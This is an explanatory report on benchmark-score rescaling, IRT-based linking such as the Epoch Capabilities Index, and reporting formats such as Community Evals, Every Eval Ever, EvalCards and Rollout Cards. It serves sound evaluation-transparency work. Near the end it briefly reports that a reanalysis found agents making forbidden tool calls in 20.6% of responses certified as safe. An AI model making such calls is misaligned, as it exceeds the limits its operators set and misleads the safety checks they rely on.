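MuSR has three parts with different numbers of options, and Hugging Face rescaled each part before averaging them. In its worked example, a model scores 70 on murder mysteries (two options), 40 on object placement (five) and 60 on team allocation (three). The rescaled scores are 40, 25 and 40, which average 35. A second model with raw scores of 60, 52 and 60 would have a higher raw mean than the first (57.3 against 56.7) but a lower rescaled mean (33.3 against 35). Rescaling can therefore change how models rank even within one benchmark, if its parts have different baselines. The same applies to BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks for which Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists between 2 and 19 options.

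Normalising MMLU-Pro scores with a baseline of 10 assumes that every question has ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of the questions have fewer. These have three to nine options, so the true baseline is somewhere between 10.2 and 14.0. Raising the baseline from 10 to 14 changes the normalised score for a raw 80 only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.7, but it cuts the normalised score for a raw 18.6 from 9.6 to 5.4.

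The maintainers agreed and welcomed a proposal to group questions by their number of options and rescale each group separately, but later closed the discussion for inactivity. (A plain average of the groups would have created a new problem by giving the ten-option questions, 83% of the test, the same weight as each of the seven other groups.) MuSR had a similar flaw. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, a maintainer confirmed to recojt that the leaderboard assumed five options for every object placement question, although the actual number varies from two to five.

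### The Llama-2-7B scores that a user could not reproduce

A user in the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* applied the published normalisation rules to the leaderboard's raw results for Llama-2-7B and got different numbers for four of the six benchmarks. The user also posted the code, so most of the differences can be traced.

| Benchmark | Published | User's value | Cause of the difference |
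|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.19 | 18.48 | The user took prompt-level accuracy alone |
| BBH | 10.35 | 10.35 | No difference |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.21 | 1.33 | Possibly the weighting of subjects |
| GPQA | 2.24 | 1.84 | Probably separate rescaling of GPQA's subsets |
| MuSR | 3.76 | 3.76 | No difference |
| MMLU-Pro | 9.57 | 18.61 | The user's code had a baseline of 0 |

For MMLU-Pro, the correct baseline settles the matter: 100 × (18.61 − 10) / 90 = 9.57.

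Correcting for random guessing doesn't explain the IFEval gap, because IFEval's baseline is 0. The results file contains two strict accuracies, 18.48 at prompt level and 31.89 at instruction level. Another user guessed that the leaderboard showed their average, and (18.48 + 31.89) / 2 does round to 25.19. Hugging Face's documentation lists both accuracies but doesn't mention averaging them.

The GPQA explanation is less certain. The user's code rescales each subset of GPQA and averages the results, while Hugging Face's guide treats GPQA as a single task. The code also weights every MATH subject equally, so its average would differ from the share of all problems solved if some subjects have more problems than others.

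The overall average would not have revealed these errors. The published average of 8.72 is close to the 9.06 average of the user's six values because the errors of nine points on MMLU-Pro and almost seven on IFEval go in opposite directions.

This user had the original results, a written guide and the skill to write the code, but still needed a stranger's guess. The leaderboard's code for this step was private. Ilyasch2, in *Raw results to normalized results*, had similar trouble recovering the MuSR score. A reader who finds a rescaled score copied into a model card has much less information, and may not realise that the score was rescaled.

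Undoing the formula at least shows how much of the gap between two scores rescaling could explain. QwQ-32B's MMLU-Pro score on the leaderboard is 11.96, which is 64 points below its score from Artificial Analysis. The leaderboard score would be 20.8 as a raw score, so rescaling accounts for about nine of the 64 points.

### Averages over different sets of tests

So far every model has taken every test, but in model cards developers choose which scores to report. Suppose model A's developer also publishes a score of 10 on Z, a very hard open-answer test that B's developer skipped. A's rescaled mean drops from 50 to 36.7, below B's 48.8, although neither model has changed. A would have kept its lead if its developer had not reported the score on Z.

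Most combinations of model and benchmark have no published score. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores reported by developers, which fill 10.3% of a table of 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, started with a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks that was 7.6% filled. The available scores are mostly for popular models on popular benchmarks.

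Two models can be compared on the tests they share, but a large group of models may have very few or no tests in common. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) argues that leaving out tests or models can bias the result, and proposes combining rankings instead of scores. If a test ranks model 1 above model 2 and nobody has run model 3 on it, model 3 could be first, second or third. The method gives these possibilities equal weight, so it assigns model 3 a 1/3 probability of beating model 1 and a 2/3 probability of beating model 2. It adds up such values over all tests to get the final ranking.

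Using ranks avoids the problem of scales, since ranks have no units, but it ignores how large the gaps between scores are. It also benefits a developer who left out a test because the model did badly, since the missing result counts as an average one.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead predict the missing scores. After merging duplicate models and benchmarks and dropping those with few scores, they found that two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation in scores on shared benchmarks. When they hid known scores and predicted them, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a test is worth running, but not to rank two models with similar scores.

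### Linking tests through the models they share

Exam boards use item response theory to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates question difficulty and student ability together. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a version of this method to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed that version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores for 179 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

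Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects from a model:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the series of grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

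| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If one model's only score is 59% on WeirdML and another's is 72% on ARC-AGI, the index puts both at about 150. For weaker models, the WeirdML score is the higher one, with 39% corresponding to 25% on ARC-AGI. The index's curves match the two tests along the whole range, whereas a straight-line rescaling could match them at only a few points.

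The software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the published scores. This works only if enough models have scores on several benchmarks. If two groups of benchmarks had no model in common, adding 10 to every difficulty and capability in one group would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so it would be impossible to tell from the data which group is harder. Epoch AI therefore requires at least four scores per model. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

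Epoch AI still starts with ordinary rescaling. The curve falls to 0 for very weak models, but random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, so Epoch subtracts that guessing baseline. It also lowers the maximum for benchmarks with known errors. In the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, about 43% of the problems in the easier tiers had errors, so the maximum becomes 57% and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%.

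### What linking assumes

The index uses one number to describe a model's capability, and there is decent evidence that this works as an approximation. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. But Ho and colleagues found systematic prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI also points out that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being excellent at its speciality.

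Studies of individual questions also suggest that model ability has more than one dimension. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions from the first Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks and used three factors, one of them mostly about resisting common misconceptions. It found no decisive ranking among the leading models. Batzner and colleagues fitted a simpler statistical model, with a single ability for each AI model, to three datasets including GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI uses whole-benchmark scores because nothing more detailed is published for many benchmarks.

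Correct names are important when working with whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues warn that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. Failing to match two names for the same benchmark can have a similar effect when models have scores under both. Lin and Lin measured the effect of duplicates by adding four copies of a benchmark to their table. Models moved by an average of 5.9 places with a simple average of standardised scores, and by 1.9 with a linking method like Epoch AI's. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.6.

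Lin and Lin also tested whether linking predicts model rankings better than averaging does. They hid some benchmarks, ranked the models on the rest, and compared the result with the rankings on the hidden ones. In the larger of their two comparisons, the average correlation was 0.80 for linking and 0.77 for averaging. The gain is useful but small, given how much more complicated linking is.

A model's index can also change when the model has no new results, because new scores for other models alter the benchmarks' estimated difficulties. Ho and colleagues suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet.

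### What no rescaling repairs

Rescaling does not remove the effects of different evaluation settings. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6 on MMLU with the original code and 48.8 with EleutherAI's harness. Rescaling changes these scores to 51.5 and 31.7, which widens the gap from 15 points to 20. Linking treats such a gap as noise or as a difference in capability. When Lin and Lin removed 38 of their 148 benchmarks because of unresolved differences in settings, the correlation with hidden rankings rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for the same models and targets.

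When a model has been tested under multiple settings, Epoch AI takes its highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This favours models that people have tested more often. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five will on average be about 2.3 points above the average run by luck alone.

Selective reporting is harder to correct, because developers may omit scores precisely because they are low. The estimated curve can fill a gap only by assuming that the model would have done about as well as its other results suggest. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, and reduces the problem by running 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and taking scores for another 32 from external leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, it relies on developers' reports.

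Rescaling also cannot show whether a model saw the test items in training. If memorised answers raise a score from 50 to 60 on a four-option test, rescaling turns the 10-point advantage into 13.3 points. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) explains that item response theory can help to find suspicious cases, because it shows when a model does much better on one benchmark than its other results predict. But the cause could also be legitimate specialisation, and a model that had seen the questions of many benchmarks would look capable instead of suspicious.

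## Would fixed identifiers at the time of reporting work better?

Name normalisation and rescaling both begin after someone has published a score. The alternative is to have whoever reports the score pick the benchmark's identifier from a list, so nobody has to interpret a label later. Hugging Face launched such a system, Community Evals, in February 2026. It prevents most naming errors for the benchmarks on its list, but the list is short, and people reporting scores can still omit nearly all details of how they ran the test.

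### How a benchmark gets its identifier

Under this system, a benchmark's identifier is the address of its dataset on the hub. The maintainers add a file named eval.yaml, which gives the benchmark's name, a short description and at least one task. Each task has its own identifier and leaderboard. For example, the dataset "Idavidrein/gpqa" has a task named "gpqa_diamond", so readers can tell that a score under that task comes from the 198 Diamond questions rather than all 448.

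The file can also specify how to run the test. Hugging Face's example for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), written for the Inspect harness, lists the columns that hold the question, image and answer. It includes a prompt for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and sets OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader. It doesn't set a temperature or an output limit.

Benchmarks that use another harness need to specify much less. The minimal example, for the 2026 AIME contest, contains only a name, a description, one task and the harness, "math-arena". Anyone who wants to know the prompt or scoring rule has to look in that harness's code.

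### One entry, field by field

A model's scores go into files in the .eval_results folder of the model's repository. The format needs no field for the model's name because the file's location identifies the model. The table shows the fields of Hugging Face's example entry.

| Field | Required? | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset: id | yes | cais/hle | the registered benchmark |
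| Dataset: task_id | yes | default | the task within the benchmark |
| Dataset: revision | no | a hash | the exact version of the dataset |
| value | yes | 20.90 | the score |
| verifyToken | no | a token | proof that others can audit the run |
| date | no | 2025-01-15 | when the test ran |
| source | no | a link, a display name and a username | where the result comes from |
| notes | no | no-tools | anything else about the setup |

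The older model-index format required a metric field, which the Yi-34B block filled with "AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot)". The new format has no metric field, so that mistake is no longer possible. But readers now have to look for the metric in the benchmark's definition, which may not include it.

The optional fields can also mislead when they are empty. If an entry has no date, the hub uses the date of the upload, so a two-year-old result added today would look new. If it has no revision, readers can't tell whether the maintainers corrected the questions before or after the model was tested.

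A fixed identifier also has to be correct. The example entry gives HLE's task as "default", but the example eval.yaml for the same benchmark names the task "hle" and uses "default" for the dataset's configuration. At least one example seems out of date.

### The free text moves to the notes

An entry needs only a dataset, a task and a value. That is enough to put "HLE", "HLE-Full" and "Humanity's Last Exam" in one column, but the column can still mix different tests. Hugging Face's example for HLE defines a single task, which includes the questions with images. Z.ai's score of 40.5 for GLM-5.2 is from the text-only questions, and its score of 54.7 is from a run with tools. Both could appear under "cais/hle", and readers could tell them apart only by the notes.

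The notes are free text, so one developer can write "no-tools", another "w/o tools" and a third nothing. The unit is also missing.

Programs that read the leaderboards face the same gaps. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists the fields for each result as rank, model, score, author, source, file name, pull request number, notes and whether the result is verified. There is no separate field for the prompt, temperature or harness. To compare only runs without tools, software would have to interpret the notes, which is the same work as name normalisation on a smaller scale.

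According to Hugging Face's launch post, *Community Evals* (2026), reported results must match the task definition, but most entries contain nothing that shows whether they do.

### What the badges mean

The hub displays up to four badges next to a score. "Leaderboard" links to the benchmark, and "source" links to the logs or publication behind the result. "Verified" means that the test ran with Inspect on Hugging Face's computing service. This badge is good evidence that the run happened as described, but a developer could presumably start such a run itself, so it doesn't show that a third party produced the result.

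The "community" badge marks a score proposed in an open pull request (a request to change the model's repository). Anyone can propose a score for any model, and it appears without the developer's approval. If the developer accepts the request, the score no longer qualifies for the badge, even though the same outsider ran the test. The badge therefore can't replace a field that records who did the evaluation.

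Developers can also remove a score they dispute by closing the request to add it, or hide results on their model's page. Benchmark maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard, which also removes that benchmark's results from the model's public page. These powers are useful against mistakes and spam, but a developer can also use them to hide an accurate low score. Readers can still find the discussion and the history of changes if they look.

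The EvalEval Coalition, which runs Evaluation Cards, uses "verified" differently from Hugging Face. Its *Get a verified checkmark* explains that the checkmark means the data came through the organisation's Hugging Face account. A developer's score that nobody has repeated could therefore have EvalEval's checkmark but not Hugging Face's badge.

### A short list of benchmarks

Community Evals started with a shortlist of four benchmarks. In March 2026, OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026), a ranking by Hugging Face's evaluation team, covered 11. For comparison, Evaluation Cards had 635 benchmarks that June. Hugging Face's documentation describes the feature as a work in progress and tells maintainers to get in touch to join the list. (Anyone can retrieve the current list with a query to the hub.)

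Maintainers can ask for their benchmark to be added in *New Benchmark Dataset*, a discussion thread on the hub. Staff accepted Encyclo-K, a test built from knowledge statements, soon after its maintainers added an eval.yaml file. Staff told another applicant that they were limiting the number of benchmarks for now so that the existing ones could grow first.

Some tests don't fit the format. One researcher's Estonian translation of IFEval couldn't be added yet because checking whether a model followed the instructions requires custom code. The researcher's Estonian version of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, could be added after small changes, such as labelling the answers A and B instead of 1 and 2.

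Approval helps prevent duplicate official identifiers. Anyone can upload a copy of GPQA, and if every copy could become a benchmark, the test would soon have several. But a developer who reports 20 scores may find that only a few of the benchmarks have identifiers, and will still have to type the other scores into a table.

### The Every Eval Ever format

Every Eval Ever, the repository behind Evaluation Cards, started in the same month with nearly the opposite approach. It accepts results for any benchmark and from any source, and provides many fields for context. Batzner and colleagues divide each record into five blocks:

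| Block | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Source | who ran the test, and whether the record comes from a run or from a published document |
| Model | developer and model name, and the remote service or local software that ran the model |
| Configuration | temperature, number of samples and other settings |
| Results | score, uncertainty, and the metric's direction, type and range |
| Individual answers (optional) | prompts, outputs, reference answers and scores, plus tool calls for agents |

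The results block records a metric's direction and range, which Community Evals leaves open. A field named "lower_is_better" gives the direction, and the range shows whether a score of 0.9 is out of 1 or out of 100. If a metric has levels such as low, medium and high, the record can store the levels as numbers and keep their names.

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format, and about 110 more commented informally. The format included a field only if at least one existing source reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected that others could supply it in future. Anything else could go into a section for additional details.

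Few of the fields are required. If a contributor doesn't know the temperature, the record marks it as missing instead of assuming a default. Harnesses have different defaults, so an assumed value could be wrong.

The repository also keeps results that contradict each other. Each run has a unique identifier, and nobody can quietly overwrite an accepted record. Errors lead to an explicit correction or retraction. LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores can therefore both stay, with their different harnesses recorded in the metadata. However, one result collected from two websites can appear as two runs, and whoever analyses the data has to find the duplicates.

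An automatic check rejects records with missing required fields, the wrong type of data or values outside a fixed list. It can't verify that a temperature is correct, and it accepts records without one.

### Sending results from one system to the other

The two systems are easier to use together than separately. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that turns the repository's records into the short entries for model pages. Each entry links back to the full record, so a reader who sees only a score on a model page can look up whatever settings the record contains.

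The converter takes the dataset, the task, the score and the date from the record and adds the link. In the guide's example, a score of 96.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also has the note "8-shot CoT". The converter supports four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K.

Names still have to match before the converter can write an entry. Writer's record for Kimi-K2-Thinking gives the benchmark as "GPQA Diamond" and the dataset as "reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond", a copy of the official dataset. If the converter copied these two fields literally, the entry would point to an unregistered dataset and a task that doesn't exist. Existing results therefore still need a normaliser to map their old labels to the fixed identifiers.

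Before it proposes anything, the converter reads all the entries in the model's repository and in its open pull requests. It then compares them with the new result by dataset and task, and puts the result in one of four classes:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| already_present | the page or an open request already has this score |
| score_conflict | there is a different score for the same dataset and task |
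| missing_hf_model | the converter can't find the model on the hub |
| ready | none of the above applies |

The contributor then reviews the proposed files and must type "OPEN PRS" before the converter submits any.

Two scores can conflict even when both are correct. GLM-5.2's HLE scores with and without tools would conflict because they share a dataset and a task. Scores of 0.843 and 84.3 might also conflict, unless the converter changes them to the same unit first, which the guide doesn't mention. A person can recognise both cases quickly, which is a good reason for the review step.

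The third class shows another limit of Community Evals. Community Evals stores scores in a model's repository, so it has no place for the scores of a closed model such as GPT-5, which has no repository on the hub. Every Eval Ever can include such models, which are among those people test most.

### EvalCards and Rollout Cards

Two other proposals would add more information about each result. *EvalCards* is a one-page summary that a developer would publish with a new model. It lists the input types, output types and languages tested, and every benchmark with its metric and score. It has separate columns for zero-shot scores and scores from other kinds of prompting, and sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments.

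The team filled in cards for three models from public documents, and the result shows how much developers leave out:

| Model | Capability benchmarks listed | Metric found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 | 5 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 13 | 0 |

The team often had to search the cited papers and benchmark websites to find the metric, even for OLMo 2, an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

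A more detailed form also doesn't guarantee clear entries. When the team couldn't tell how a developer had prompted a model, it put the score in the column for alternative prompting, so the column can mean either "not zero-shot" or "unknown". In the November 2025 version of *EvalCards*, OLMo 2's metric for IFEval is "Pass@1", with a footnote that the prompt was "Loose". Loose is one of IFEval's scoring rules, not a type of prompt. The card also doesn't show whether the score is for whole prompts or single instructions. The developer could have avoided such guesses by filling in its own card, as the proposal recommends.

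Rollout Cards go further and preserve the run itself. A rollout is the record of one attempt by an agent, including its messages, tool calls, the responses it received, the files it made and any failures. Masters and colleagues want researchers to publish these records with the rule used to score them and a list of what the rule ignored. For example, if the rule ignored how long each action took, the list would include action times, so someone studying speed would know to go back to the full record.

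This is the only one of the four formats designed to let others apply a different scoring rule to an agent's whole run. Every Eval Ever can store prompts, outputs and tool calls, but they are optional. This format would also expose missing runs. In the team's audit of 50 code repositories, 31 entries dropped failed runs without any visible count, 11 silently included them in the score, and nine logged them, but not next to the score.

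Researchers can also use stored runs to answer questions that the original study didn't address. Masters and colleagues reanalysed records from GAP, a study of whether agents use tools safely, and found that 20.6% of the responses GAP had certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

Full records require someone to store, check and publish far more data. They contain the test questions, which could then end up in training data, and may contain private or licensed material. The format allows redacted or restricted records for such cases, but outsiders can rescore only the parts they can see. A stored run also can't show how the model would have done with another prompt or scaffold.

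### Should the settings be compulsory?

Reuel et al. and Batzner et al. both argue against long lists of required fields. Reuel et al. point out that earlier checklists made developers enter the same information repeatedly, and that few developers adopted them. If Evaluation Cards had accepted only results that reported all of its basic settings, it would have lost 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Incomplete results are still useful, because a 15-point gap between two scores is a warning to readers even if neither score was reported with any settings.

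But a permissive format gives developers little reason to change. Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no grades or pass marks. They rely on making the gaps visible, and don't test whether this leads anyone to fill them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* acknowledges that developers and leaderboard operators can still withhold settings, although the records can now mark them as missing.

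People can also fill in required fields incorrectly. The model-index format required a metric, but people entered benchmark names instead. If a temperature field were compulsory, they might guess the value, especially when entering someone else's results.

How hard it is to report settings depends mostly on where a result comes from. A harness log contains most of them, so a converter can copy them with little effort. Someone copying a score from a 2023 paper may have no way to find them. It would make sense to require settings for new runs and accept incomplete records for older results. Every Eval Ever already has a field that distinguishes a run from a published document, so its automatic check could apply a different standard to each. For new runs, "unknown" should remain a valid answer, as long as software doesn't count it as disclosure.

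Community Evals could do the same for a few settings, such as tool use, number of worked examples and output limit. Three short fields would be much easier to fill in than a full EvalCard, and would distinguish GLM-5.2's two HLE scores without anyone having to interpret a note.

### Who uses the new formats?

Every Eval Ever has grown quickly. Batzner and colleagues counted more than 200,000 results in May 2026, and the EvalEval Coalition later put the total at around 229,000. IBM Research estimates that repeating the tests would cost up to $370,000. A single website supplies most of the runs, so these totals mostly measure how much the project has collected and don't show that developers have changed how they report.

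Reactions to Community Evals at its launch were few but mostly positive, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Some recent open-weight models have structured results on their pages, such as the GPQA Diamond score for Upstage's Solar Open 2. GLM-5.2's page received a proposal to add two Terminal-Bench scores. Outsiders can submit such entries, so they don't prove that the developers have adopted the format.

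There is little evidence that major developers submit their own results. The EvalEval Coalition calls on all of them to do so through their official accounts, but gives no figures on how many have. Every Eval Ever has authors from IBM, Meta and Writer but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Volunteers also copy scores from papers and leaderboards, so a collection can contain a developer's scores even if the developer didn't submit them.

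EvalCards and Rollout Cards are at an earlier stage. The *EvalCards* team made its three examples itself and describes the format as preliminary and its usefulness as not yet tested. Masters and colleagues have published 21 sets of Rollout Cards records, 17 of them with full traces of the runs, and software for producing more.
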